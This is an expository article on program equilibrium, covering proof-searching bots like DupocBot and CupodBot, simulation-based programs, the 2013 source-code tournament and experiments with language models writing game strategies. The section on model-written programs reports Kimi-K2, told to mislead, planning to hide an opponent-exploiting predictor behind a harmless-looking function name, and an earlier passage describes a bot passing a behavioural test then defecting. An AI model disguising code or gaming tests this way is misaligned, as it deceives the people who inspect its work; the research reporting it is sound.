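No one could run FairBot as described so far, because against DefectBot it would search forever for a proof that doesn't exist and never defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat it as a formula of arithmetic, which is true or false of each opponent whether or not a computer can determine which.

Critch makes it a real program by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. If no proof that short exists, the program defects. This version always halts. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

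With a limit of ten characters, no useful proof fits, so two DupocBots defect against each other. Löb's theorem doesn't settle what happens with a larger limit, because the proof it guarantees may be too long. Critch proved a version of the theorem that accounts for limits on proof length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two DupocBots with limit k cooperate", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold.

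How fast f must grow depends on how long the proofs are. A proof about the number k has to contain k written out, which takes a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of k. The argument also requires proofs that other proofs exist, and these can be longer than the proofs they describe. Critch expects them to be longer only by a constant factor in a well-designed system. In that case f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. DupocBot's limit, f(k) = k, grows much faster than that. When k rises from a million to a billion, the limit grows a thousandfold, but the number of digits in k only goes from seven to ten.

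Programs that differ from each other need a higher limit on proof length, because a proof about an opponent has to mention its text. Critch therefore lets the limit grow with the length of that text. If the extra allowance is large enough, any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other, once both limits are above some threshold. An allowance slightly greater than six times the square of the opponent's length would be enough. For an opponent of 1,000 characters, that is a little over six million extra characters of proof.

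The theorem doesn't give the threshold. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem how to calculate the limit that a given pair of programs needs.

Finding the proof can also take far too long. The simplest method tries every string of characters in order, which is hopeless even for proofs of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the order of the search. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they can finish in a fraction of a second. But this helps only when a proof exists. Before DupocBot defects, it has to rule out every string up to its limit, unless it has a shorter way to show that none of them works.

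### Small changes that reverse the outcome

DupocBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues compare it with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. CupodBot never defects against a cooperator, so it seems the more cooperative of the two.

Two CupodBots nevertheless defect against each other when k is large. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so the prediction is again self-fulfilling, and Critch's theorem supplies the proof. With the standard payoffs, the outcomes for large k are:

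| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Critch and colleagues conjectured the result for DupocBot against CupodBot in 2022 but couldn't prove it. Exchanging C and D in one program seems to give the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. But the symmetry is incomplete, because the exchange doesn't reach inside the part that checks proofs.

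Duclaux and colleagues proved the result in 2026 by choosing a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Their argument goes like this:

1. Add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, with an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1. The axiom doesn't fix which is which.
2. Take any proof and exchange the two symbols throughout. The result is also a valid proof, and it has the same length.
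3. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the actions turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible, because DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.
5. Both searches therefore fail. DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates, and their owners get 5 and 0.

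This holds for every limit k, whereas the results for two copies of the same program hold only above a threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of it, but a reader who trusts Lean and the logic library the code builds on needs to examine only ten definitions to know what the theorems mean.

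The same work corrected a mistake about another program, DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had set its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with mutual cooperation as the answer. But any proof that DIMCID defects also proves the if-statement, because it shows that the "if" part is false, and finding a proof of the if-statement makes DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem again, DIMCID defects against every opponent for large limits, so it gets 5 against CooperateBot instead of 3.

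A player who submits any of these programs therefore can't reliably predict what it will do just by reading the code. Critch and colleagues argue that this is a problem for the whole theory, because it makes little sense to say players are in equilibrium if they can't foresee the result of a single game between their own programs.

PrudentBot is another case where a detail matters. Barasz and colleagues designed it because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could safely defect and get 5. PrudentBot makes two checks before it cooperates:

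- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano Arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot both pass, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can't prove any statement unprovable, since this would prove its own consistency. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both checks, it could not cooperate with copies of itself.

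### Cooperation without a short enough proof

DupocBot needs to prove only one action of its opponent, not the opponent's whole behaviour. If the opponent halts, a complete record of its run is a proof of what it does, but even the shortest proof may exceed DupocBot's limit of k characters.

DupocBot always halts, and it cooperates with some always-halting opponents and defects against others. Any program that does this must treat some behaviourally identical programs differently. Raising DupocBot's limit on proof length changes which programs these are but doesn't eliminate them.

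A program that Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot may be an example. It cooperates with every opponent except CupodBot, which it identifies by searching for a proof, of at most k characters, that the opponent is that exact program. For large k, a program that compared the opponent's text with CupodBot's would behave the same way. DupocBot cooperates with this text-comparing version, since a short proof shows that DupocBot's text isn't CupodBot's.

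CupodTrollBot also cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its proof search fails. To verify this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot's search through proofs of up to k characters fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists. If there is none, DupocBot defects because it can't verify that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and CupodTrollBot's owner gets 0.

Duclaux and colleagues use another program to show that the failure of a search doesn't always have such a short proof. The program looks for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself, and cooperates if it finds one. Finding such a proof would make it cooperate, so the proof would be wrong. It therefore finds none and defects, but no proof within its limit shows that it defects. The case of CupodTrollBot depends on the harder question of how long a proof a proof system needs to show that none of its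 own proofs, up to a given length, ends in a contradiction.

Critch and colleagues see some advantage in DupocBot's strictness. Where DupocBots are common, players gain by writing programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. But this is hard for some players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network. It is much easier to run the network and see what it does.

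### Running the opponent's program

Two programs that simply run each other never finish, as Howard noticed in the 1980s. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents this with a small amount of randomness:

```
WITH PROBABILITY ε:
  DO(COOPERATE);
OTHERWISE:
  DO(HisProgram(MyProgram));
```

The program that Oesterheld calls the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with the Fair Bot's text as input, and plays the action that program outputs. It resembles tit-for-tat, but copies the opponent's simulated move instead of the opponent's move in the previous round.

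When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, but each new run has probability ε of ending the chain. The chain therefore ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates, and every earlier run copies that result, so both programs always cooperate. One of them could have an ε of zero, because the other would still end the chain.

The number of nested runs, counting the first, is 1 with probability ε, 2 with probability (1 − ε)ε, and so on, so the average is 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, each player's program needs 20 runs on average. The chain exceeds 100 runs in about 0.6% of games, so a strict time limit would occasionally turn cooperation into defection.

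A larger ε makes the program faster but easier to exploit. To find the highest safe value, suppose player 2 submits the ε-grounded program and player 1 submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Player 1's program receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't cooperate only when player 2 is testing it. Player 2's program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p. The two programs draw their random numbers separately, so player 1's expected payoff is

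3pq + 5(1 − p)q + 1(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq.

If p is 1, then q is also 1 and player 1 gets 3. For any other p, substituting the formula for q shows that player 1 loses, compared with 3,

(1 − p) × [2 − 4ε − (1 − ε)p].

The bracket is smallest when p is 1, where it equals 1 − 3ε. If ε is at most 1/3, the loss is never negative, so no program gains by deviating and two such programs are in equilibrium. If ε is above 1/3, a program that cooperates almost all the time gets slightly more than 3.

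Checking only unconditional defection would give the wrong limit on ε, because a program that defects occasionally can do better than one that always defects. DefectBot earns 1 + 4ε against the ε-grounded program, which exceeds 3 only if ε is above 1/2. But when ε is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02, while DefectBot gets 2.6. The limit also depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility gives a limit of 2/3 because it uses a payoff of 4 for a lone defector instead of 5.

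If ε is 0.05, DefectBot gets 1.2 against the ε-grounded program, whose owner gets 0.95. The program is therefore slightly exploitable, though an opponent gains nothing by exploiting it instead of cooperating. Like FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot, so its owner misses out on a payoff of 5. A worse problem is that a program that runs its opponent can get stuck if the opponent never halts, whereas the text matcher and DupocBot still return an action.

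### How much simulation can enforce

Oesterheld's method also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for one-shot games with two players. It fails with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 0.95, each run starts 1.9 new runs on average, and the number of runs can grow without end.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers. Each number lies between 0 and 1, and a program uses them as follows:

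1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, take an opening action.
3. Otherwise, run all the players' programs, itself included, on shortened copies of the sequence, with between 1 and T numbers missing from the front. These runs have smaller counts, so they finish.
4. Treat the results as the history of T earlier rounds, and respond to them as a player in a repeated game would.

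Many of these runs are duplicates. If the programs recompute them every time, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Storing the results makes the expected running time finite, growing only as a power of 1/ε, provided the programs can compute their responses quickly.

With shared random numbers, such programs can reach any combination of payoffs that the players could achieve by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than their minimax payoff. For instance, the two friends who want to spend the evening together could expect 1.5 each, because they can use the random numbers as a shared coin flip.

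Without shared random numbers, simulation can enforce less. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10, but a pirate can try to run off with 14, which leaves the cooperators with nothing. The other two can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

Suppose the pirates submit programs that simulate each other, and pirate 1 switches to one that defects three times in four. The new program can draw its random numbers so that it either always defects or always cooperates within any one player's simulations. Each of the other programs then has a 1/4 chance of detecting no defection. Because they draw their random numbers separately, one may hire a lawyer when the other doesn't. Pirate 1's expected payoff is 10.75 if they punish by hiring lawyers and about 10.66 if they punish by defecting, so pirate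 1 gains by deviating either way.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that run their opponents without reading them can't keep all three pirates cooperating in equilibrium, if they don't punish by refusing to halt. Programs that compare text can sustain this cooperation. If pirate 1's file is different, both of the other programs detect this every time and hire their lawyers, and pirate 1 gets 9. Both detect it because the text is the same for everyone who reads it, whereas a simulation gives only a sample of what a program might do.

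Sometimes running more simulations is enough to deter exploitation. In another of their games, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can be greedy and keep everything or be fair and return $4. Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability g, and player 1's program sends the money only if a simulation of player 2's program is fair. Player 2 then expects (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars, which is $2 if its program is always fair but $2.25 if it is greedy a quarter of the time. If player 1's program runs two separate simulations and requires both to be fair, player 2 expects (1 − g)²(2 + 4g) dollars, which is never more than $2, so player 2 gains nothing by being greedy.

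Simulation also loses little in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. In these games, programs without shared random numbers can reach every combination of payoffs that the players could produce by randomising separately and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. Nobody has worked out exactly what simulation can enforce in other games.

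The table compares the three approaches. Its first three rows describe the programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the last row covers more general programs of each kind.

| | Comparing text | Searching for a proof | Simulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect of rewriting a program** | Any change causes defection | None, if a short enough proof of cooperation still exists | None, if the program still halts and acts the same way |
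| **Work needed** | One pass through the text at most | Up to every string of k characters | 1/ε nested runs on average against a copy |
| **Owner's payoff against DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 − ε |
| **Payoffs it can enforce** | Any at or above minimax that separate randomising allows | Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Any above minimax with shared random numbers, and fewer without |

No general theorem supplies the result missing from the proof column. Oesterheld noted in 2022 that none of the robust approaches then known was enough to prove Tennenholtz's result for games with any number of players.

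### Programs that use different methods

A player who simulates and a player who searches for proofs can still cooperate. Oesterheld proves this for FairBot and the ε-grounded program, which we can call E:

1. If there is a proof that E cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with E.
2. If FairBot cooperates with E, then E cooperates with FairBot, because E either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
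3. So if there is a proof that E cooperates, E cooperates.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. FairBot finds it and cooperates, and so does E.

Oesterheld's explanation is that playing against E is like playing against a copy of oneself, since E almost always does whatever its opponent does.

The other two programs in the note are PrudentBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It doesn't need Löb's theorem to cooperate with E, because the statement follows directly from E's code. The same condition, used as a rule for decision trees, had no coherent outcome against a player who always defects. CIMCIC avoids that problem because it acts on whether it finds a proof, not on whether the condition is true. Against DefectBot, it finds no proof and defects.

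E cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot cannot prove that E always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is 0.05, the two programs cooperate as long as θ is at most 0.95. With a higher θ, PrudentBot defects, and E cooperates only 5% of the time.

These results mostly ignore limits on proof length, which matter most for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version that searches only for proofs of at most k characters in both of its checks. Its second check needs a proof that an opponent's search fails, the same difficulty DupocBot has with CupodTrollBot. Depending on how long such proofs have to be, this PrudentBot either cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies, or defects against them all. Adding an axiom to Peano Arithmetic solved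 the problem for unlimited searches, but the only counterpart for limited searches is a larger limit for the second check.

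## What happened when people and language models wrote such programs?

J. Graaskamp's entry in the tournaments that Axelrod reported in 1980 used the first 56 moves to test whether its opponent was a copy of itself and then, as Howard explains, adjusted its play. Every program did play a copy of itself. Games in the first round lasted 200 moves, so the test took up more than a quarter of each game.

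The test was unreliable, because another program could make the same 56 moves and then defect from the 57th on. Tit-for-tat, which does not check who its opponent is, won almost all of these tournaments.

Recognition of this kind can also arise without anyone programming it. *sophisticated ipd strategies beat simple ones* (2017) describes strategies for the repeated game trained with a genetic algorithm, which favoured the more successful ones. They evolved a "handshake" to recognise copies of themselves during play. A defector could copy this signal, just as it could copy a green beard.

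### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, held a one-shot tournament. Each entry was a function in Scheme, a version of Lisp, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in Howard's article. A program that gave no valid answer was scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector.

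Each of the twenty-one programs played every other program once, and none played a copy of itself. Each person could contribute to only one entry, and entrants could describe their programs to each other but not copy code. A text matcher would therefore have cooperated with none of the other programs.

*Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* gives the scores, and the entrants explain many of the programs in the discussion below it. The top three programs ignored the opponent's text and chose at random. One commenter then ran the whole tournament another 100 times to reduce the effect of luck:

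| Entry | What the program did | Score | Average over 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected with probability 80% | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random with equal probability | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random with equal probability | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulated the opponent, but in practice always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated the opponent and checked whether its length changed | 34 | 34.37 |
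| Quinn | Cooperated only with programs that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Searched the opponent's text for certain words | 20 | 24.24 |

Sy's program was lucky. It would be expected to cooperate about four times in twenty games, but it cooperated only once, which happens about 7% of the time. Two other entries behaved the same as CooperateBot and scored 26 and 28, so a difference of four points could be chance. Over the 100 extra runs, all three averaged about 26.1.

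Random programs also benefited from the way other entries tested them. A program that runs a random opponent a few times may happen to get exactly the responses it rewards, but the opponent may then defect in the real game.

Quinn's program, which had the best average, shows how easily a program can pass a behavioural test. The rules included an example entry that ran the opponent against one always-cooperating program and cooperated if the opponent did. Quinn's program cooperated in that test and defected against every other opponent. It also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it more than once would probably exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of 1.

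The second-best average belonged to selbram's program, a "mimic" that copied the opponent's simulated move, much as Oesterheld's program later did. Before cooperating, it checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own text exactly, which was meant to exclude programs that didn't simulate their opponents properly. Mimics typically pass on a copy that works the same way but differs slightly from the original, and no entry met the condition. The program's author had expected many more mimics and much more mutual cooperation, but the program defected in all twenty games. It scored 1 point per game and 2 more against each of the seven opponents that cooperated, for a total of 34.

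This gives a rough idea of how a text matcher would have done. It too would have defected against every other program, and most of the programs that cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with a program that simply defected. A text matcher might therefore have placed near the top even if it never matched a copy of itself.

Searching the opponent's text for particular words worked badly. The last-placed entry cooperated with selbram's program because that program contained the word "quine", but it would also have cooperated with a plain defector because the defector's text contained none of "quine", "eval" and "thread". Another entrant's program looked for the token "LightninRoy" to recognise others of its own kind, but it met none in the tournament, so the check was useless.

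Programs that examined behaviour more thoroughly had mixed results. BloodyShrimp's program averaged 34.37, the fourth-best result. The entrant nshepperd tried to write a variant of PrudentBot, but it crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's command for running code, and it scored 25. HonoreDB cut down a more ambitious program shortly before the deadline because of bugs, and the reduced version scored 23.

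Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, cites the three random winners as evidence that attempts to analyse source code had failed thoroughly. The extra runs partly support this: only one random program stayed in the top three, but the two that overtook it succeeded mainly by defecting rather than by finding partners. Because the 21 entries included three unconditional cooperators and several random programs, a program had much more to gain from defecting than from careful recognition.

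The next contest, in 2014, ruled out textual comparison. Its organiser, tetronian2, switched to a repeated game between programs written in Haskell, which could run each other but not read each other's source. Eleven programs took part.

### How well models predict what a program will do

Language models made it practical to produce and analyse many more programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested twelve models on 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models read each program's Python code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers.

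They also tested whether the models relied on helpful names. In one version, they removed comments and replaced class names, which often identify the strategy in these files. In another, they replaced nearly all names with meaningless strings.

| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
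| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Renaming everything would make a text matcher fail completely, but it lowered o4-mini's score by only 3.4 percentage points. The models did worse on programs that randomise, which had also caused problems in 2013.

The test is much easier than comparing behaviour in general, because it covers only ten moves against one known opponent. A program like Quinn's, which cooperates only with unconditional cooperators, would count as cooperative. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still choose a bad partner.

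### Programs that models wrote

The same researchers had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for two repeated games, the Prisoner's Dilemma (with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0) and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid picking up coins. Each player gets 1 point for picking up any coin and loses 2 points when the opponent picks up a coin of that player's colour.

Each match had ten stages. At every stage, both players submitted a new program, having seen the opponent's previous one and the results so far. The programs could also read both current source texts while they ran. The model first described its strategy in words and then turned the description into Python. The researchers ran ten matches for each pairing of three instructions:

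- Maximise your score.
- Maximise your score as cooperatively as possible, without deception, but defend yourself against exploitation.
- Maximise your score and mislead the opponent where that helps.

At the first stage, many programs analysed the opponent's text as they ran. This soon became less common, although the strategies kept responding to the opponent. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs from later stages as independent of the opponent's previous program. The model writing the programs still read code between stages, but its programs relied more on the moves they observed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

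Programs written under the deceptive instruction tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not score much more than them. Programs written under the cooperative instruction mostly defended themselves and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, the type that simply maximised its score always took over.

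Kimi-K2 used its opponent's code to write a deceptive program for the Coin Game. The opponent always followed the same rule for choosing a coin, so Kimi-K2 wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next step and picked the best reply. The plan was to disguise this behind a harmless-looking function called `naive_greedy_move`, but the finished program didn't contain that function. It also didn't read the opponent's current code. It used a fixed prediction based on the previous stage, which would fail if the opponent changed its rule.

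### A looser textual test

The researchers considered exact matching too fragile, so they also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. They generated the two programs in each pair separately, with no chance to agree on a text. The programs could search for keywords and patterns in the opponent's code but could not consult a language model. Ten pairs each played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

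The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. When both programs had cooperated in the previous round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Of the 58 defections, 57 came in opening rounds or after a round in which at least one program had defected.

This result is much better than two separately written text matchers would get, but similarity may not explain it. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat if the analysis was inconclusive, and tit-for-tat programs cooperate with each other without reading any code. The experiment had no comparison group without the textual test, and the programs never played against an opponent written to look similar and defect.

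The instructions suggested that a program might cooperate if the opponent's code was very short, for example under five lines. This advice was risky because DefectBot's code is well under that limit.

### Strategies in ordinary language

Glass replaced programs with short documents in English and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, apply them. In each game, one player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. The model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each pair plays twice, so that each player is the dictator once.

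Payoffs grow more slowly than the amounts received. Over the two games, each player gets about 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. A player who takes while the other shares gets 7.55, and the other gets 3.43, so each pairing is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Nine strategies played each other and themselves:

| Strategy | When it shares | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the other would share with it | 59.06 |
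| Cooperation coalition | If the other is cooperative, but not unconditionally | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | If the other would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the other reciprocates | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the other seems cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the other would share among themselves | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | If the other's decisions depend on whom it faces | 52.86 |
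| Generous | Always | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 |

Mirror is the copying rule of van der Hoek and colleagues written in plain English, so it allows either sharing or taking when it meets itself. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing, as did the two other models that Glass asked to repeat the decisions. Glass attributes this choice to the judging model, not to the strategy.

The three models disagreed on only five of the 81 decisions. Glass argues that a model can judge programs despite differences in wording, but will occasionally misread them. However, the nine documents describe different rules, so their scores don't show how reliably a model would recognise two wordings of the same rule.

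The tournament also did not include a text matcher, which could have exploited Universalizability. Universalizability would share with a text matcher because copies of a text matcher share with each other, but the text matcher would take everything. Glass's rules also banned secret handshakes, in which strategies use a keyword to recognise each other.

### Whether anyone chose exact matching

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* identifies no text matcher among the 21 entries, although one entrant had expected some "from optimists". The closest thing in the discussion is a plan posted after the tournament, whose first step was to cooperate if the two programs were equal. Its author had not had time to learn Scheme and never entered it.

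*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* likewise reports no model that chose exact matching, even though the programs received both texts and could have compared them in one line. A model had little reason to choose it, because it wrote each program without seeing the opponent's current one, so an exact match was very unlikely. If both players had copied each other's previous program, they would have swapped texts and still not matched.

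These results can't show how well text matching works among players who agree on a file beforehand, because the 2013 rules forbade such an agreement and the model experiments didn't offer one. The results also can't show that people or models would reject a published standard text if they expected to meet others who used it.

Most of the model experiments used repeated games, in which programs can cooperate without reading each other's code. This limitation remains even when the sample is larger. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), three models wrote 9,216 strategies, but these respond to the history of play rather than to other players' code.

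Researchers would have to vary access to source text while keeping the game the same to find out what that access adds. *RevengeBench* (2026) does this for one player. A model receives either no code, code reconstructed from a fixed opponent's behaviour, or the opponent's actual source, and then writes a program to beat that opponent. The opponent can't read the model's program, so neither player can make cooperation depend on whether the two programs match.
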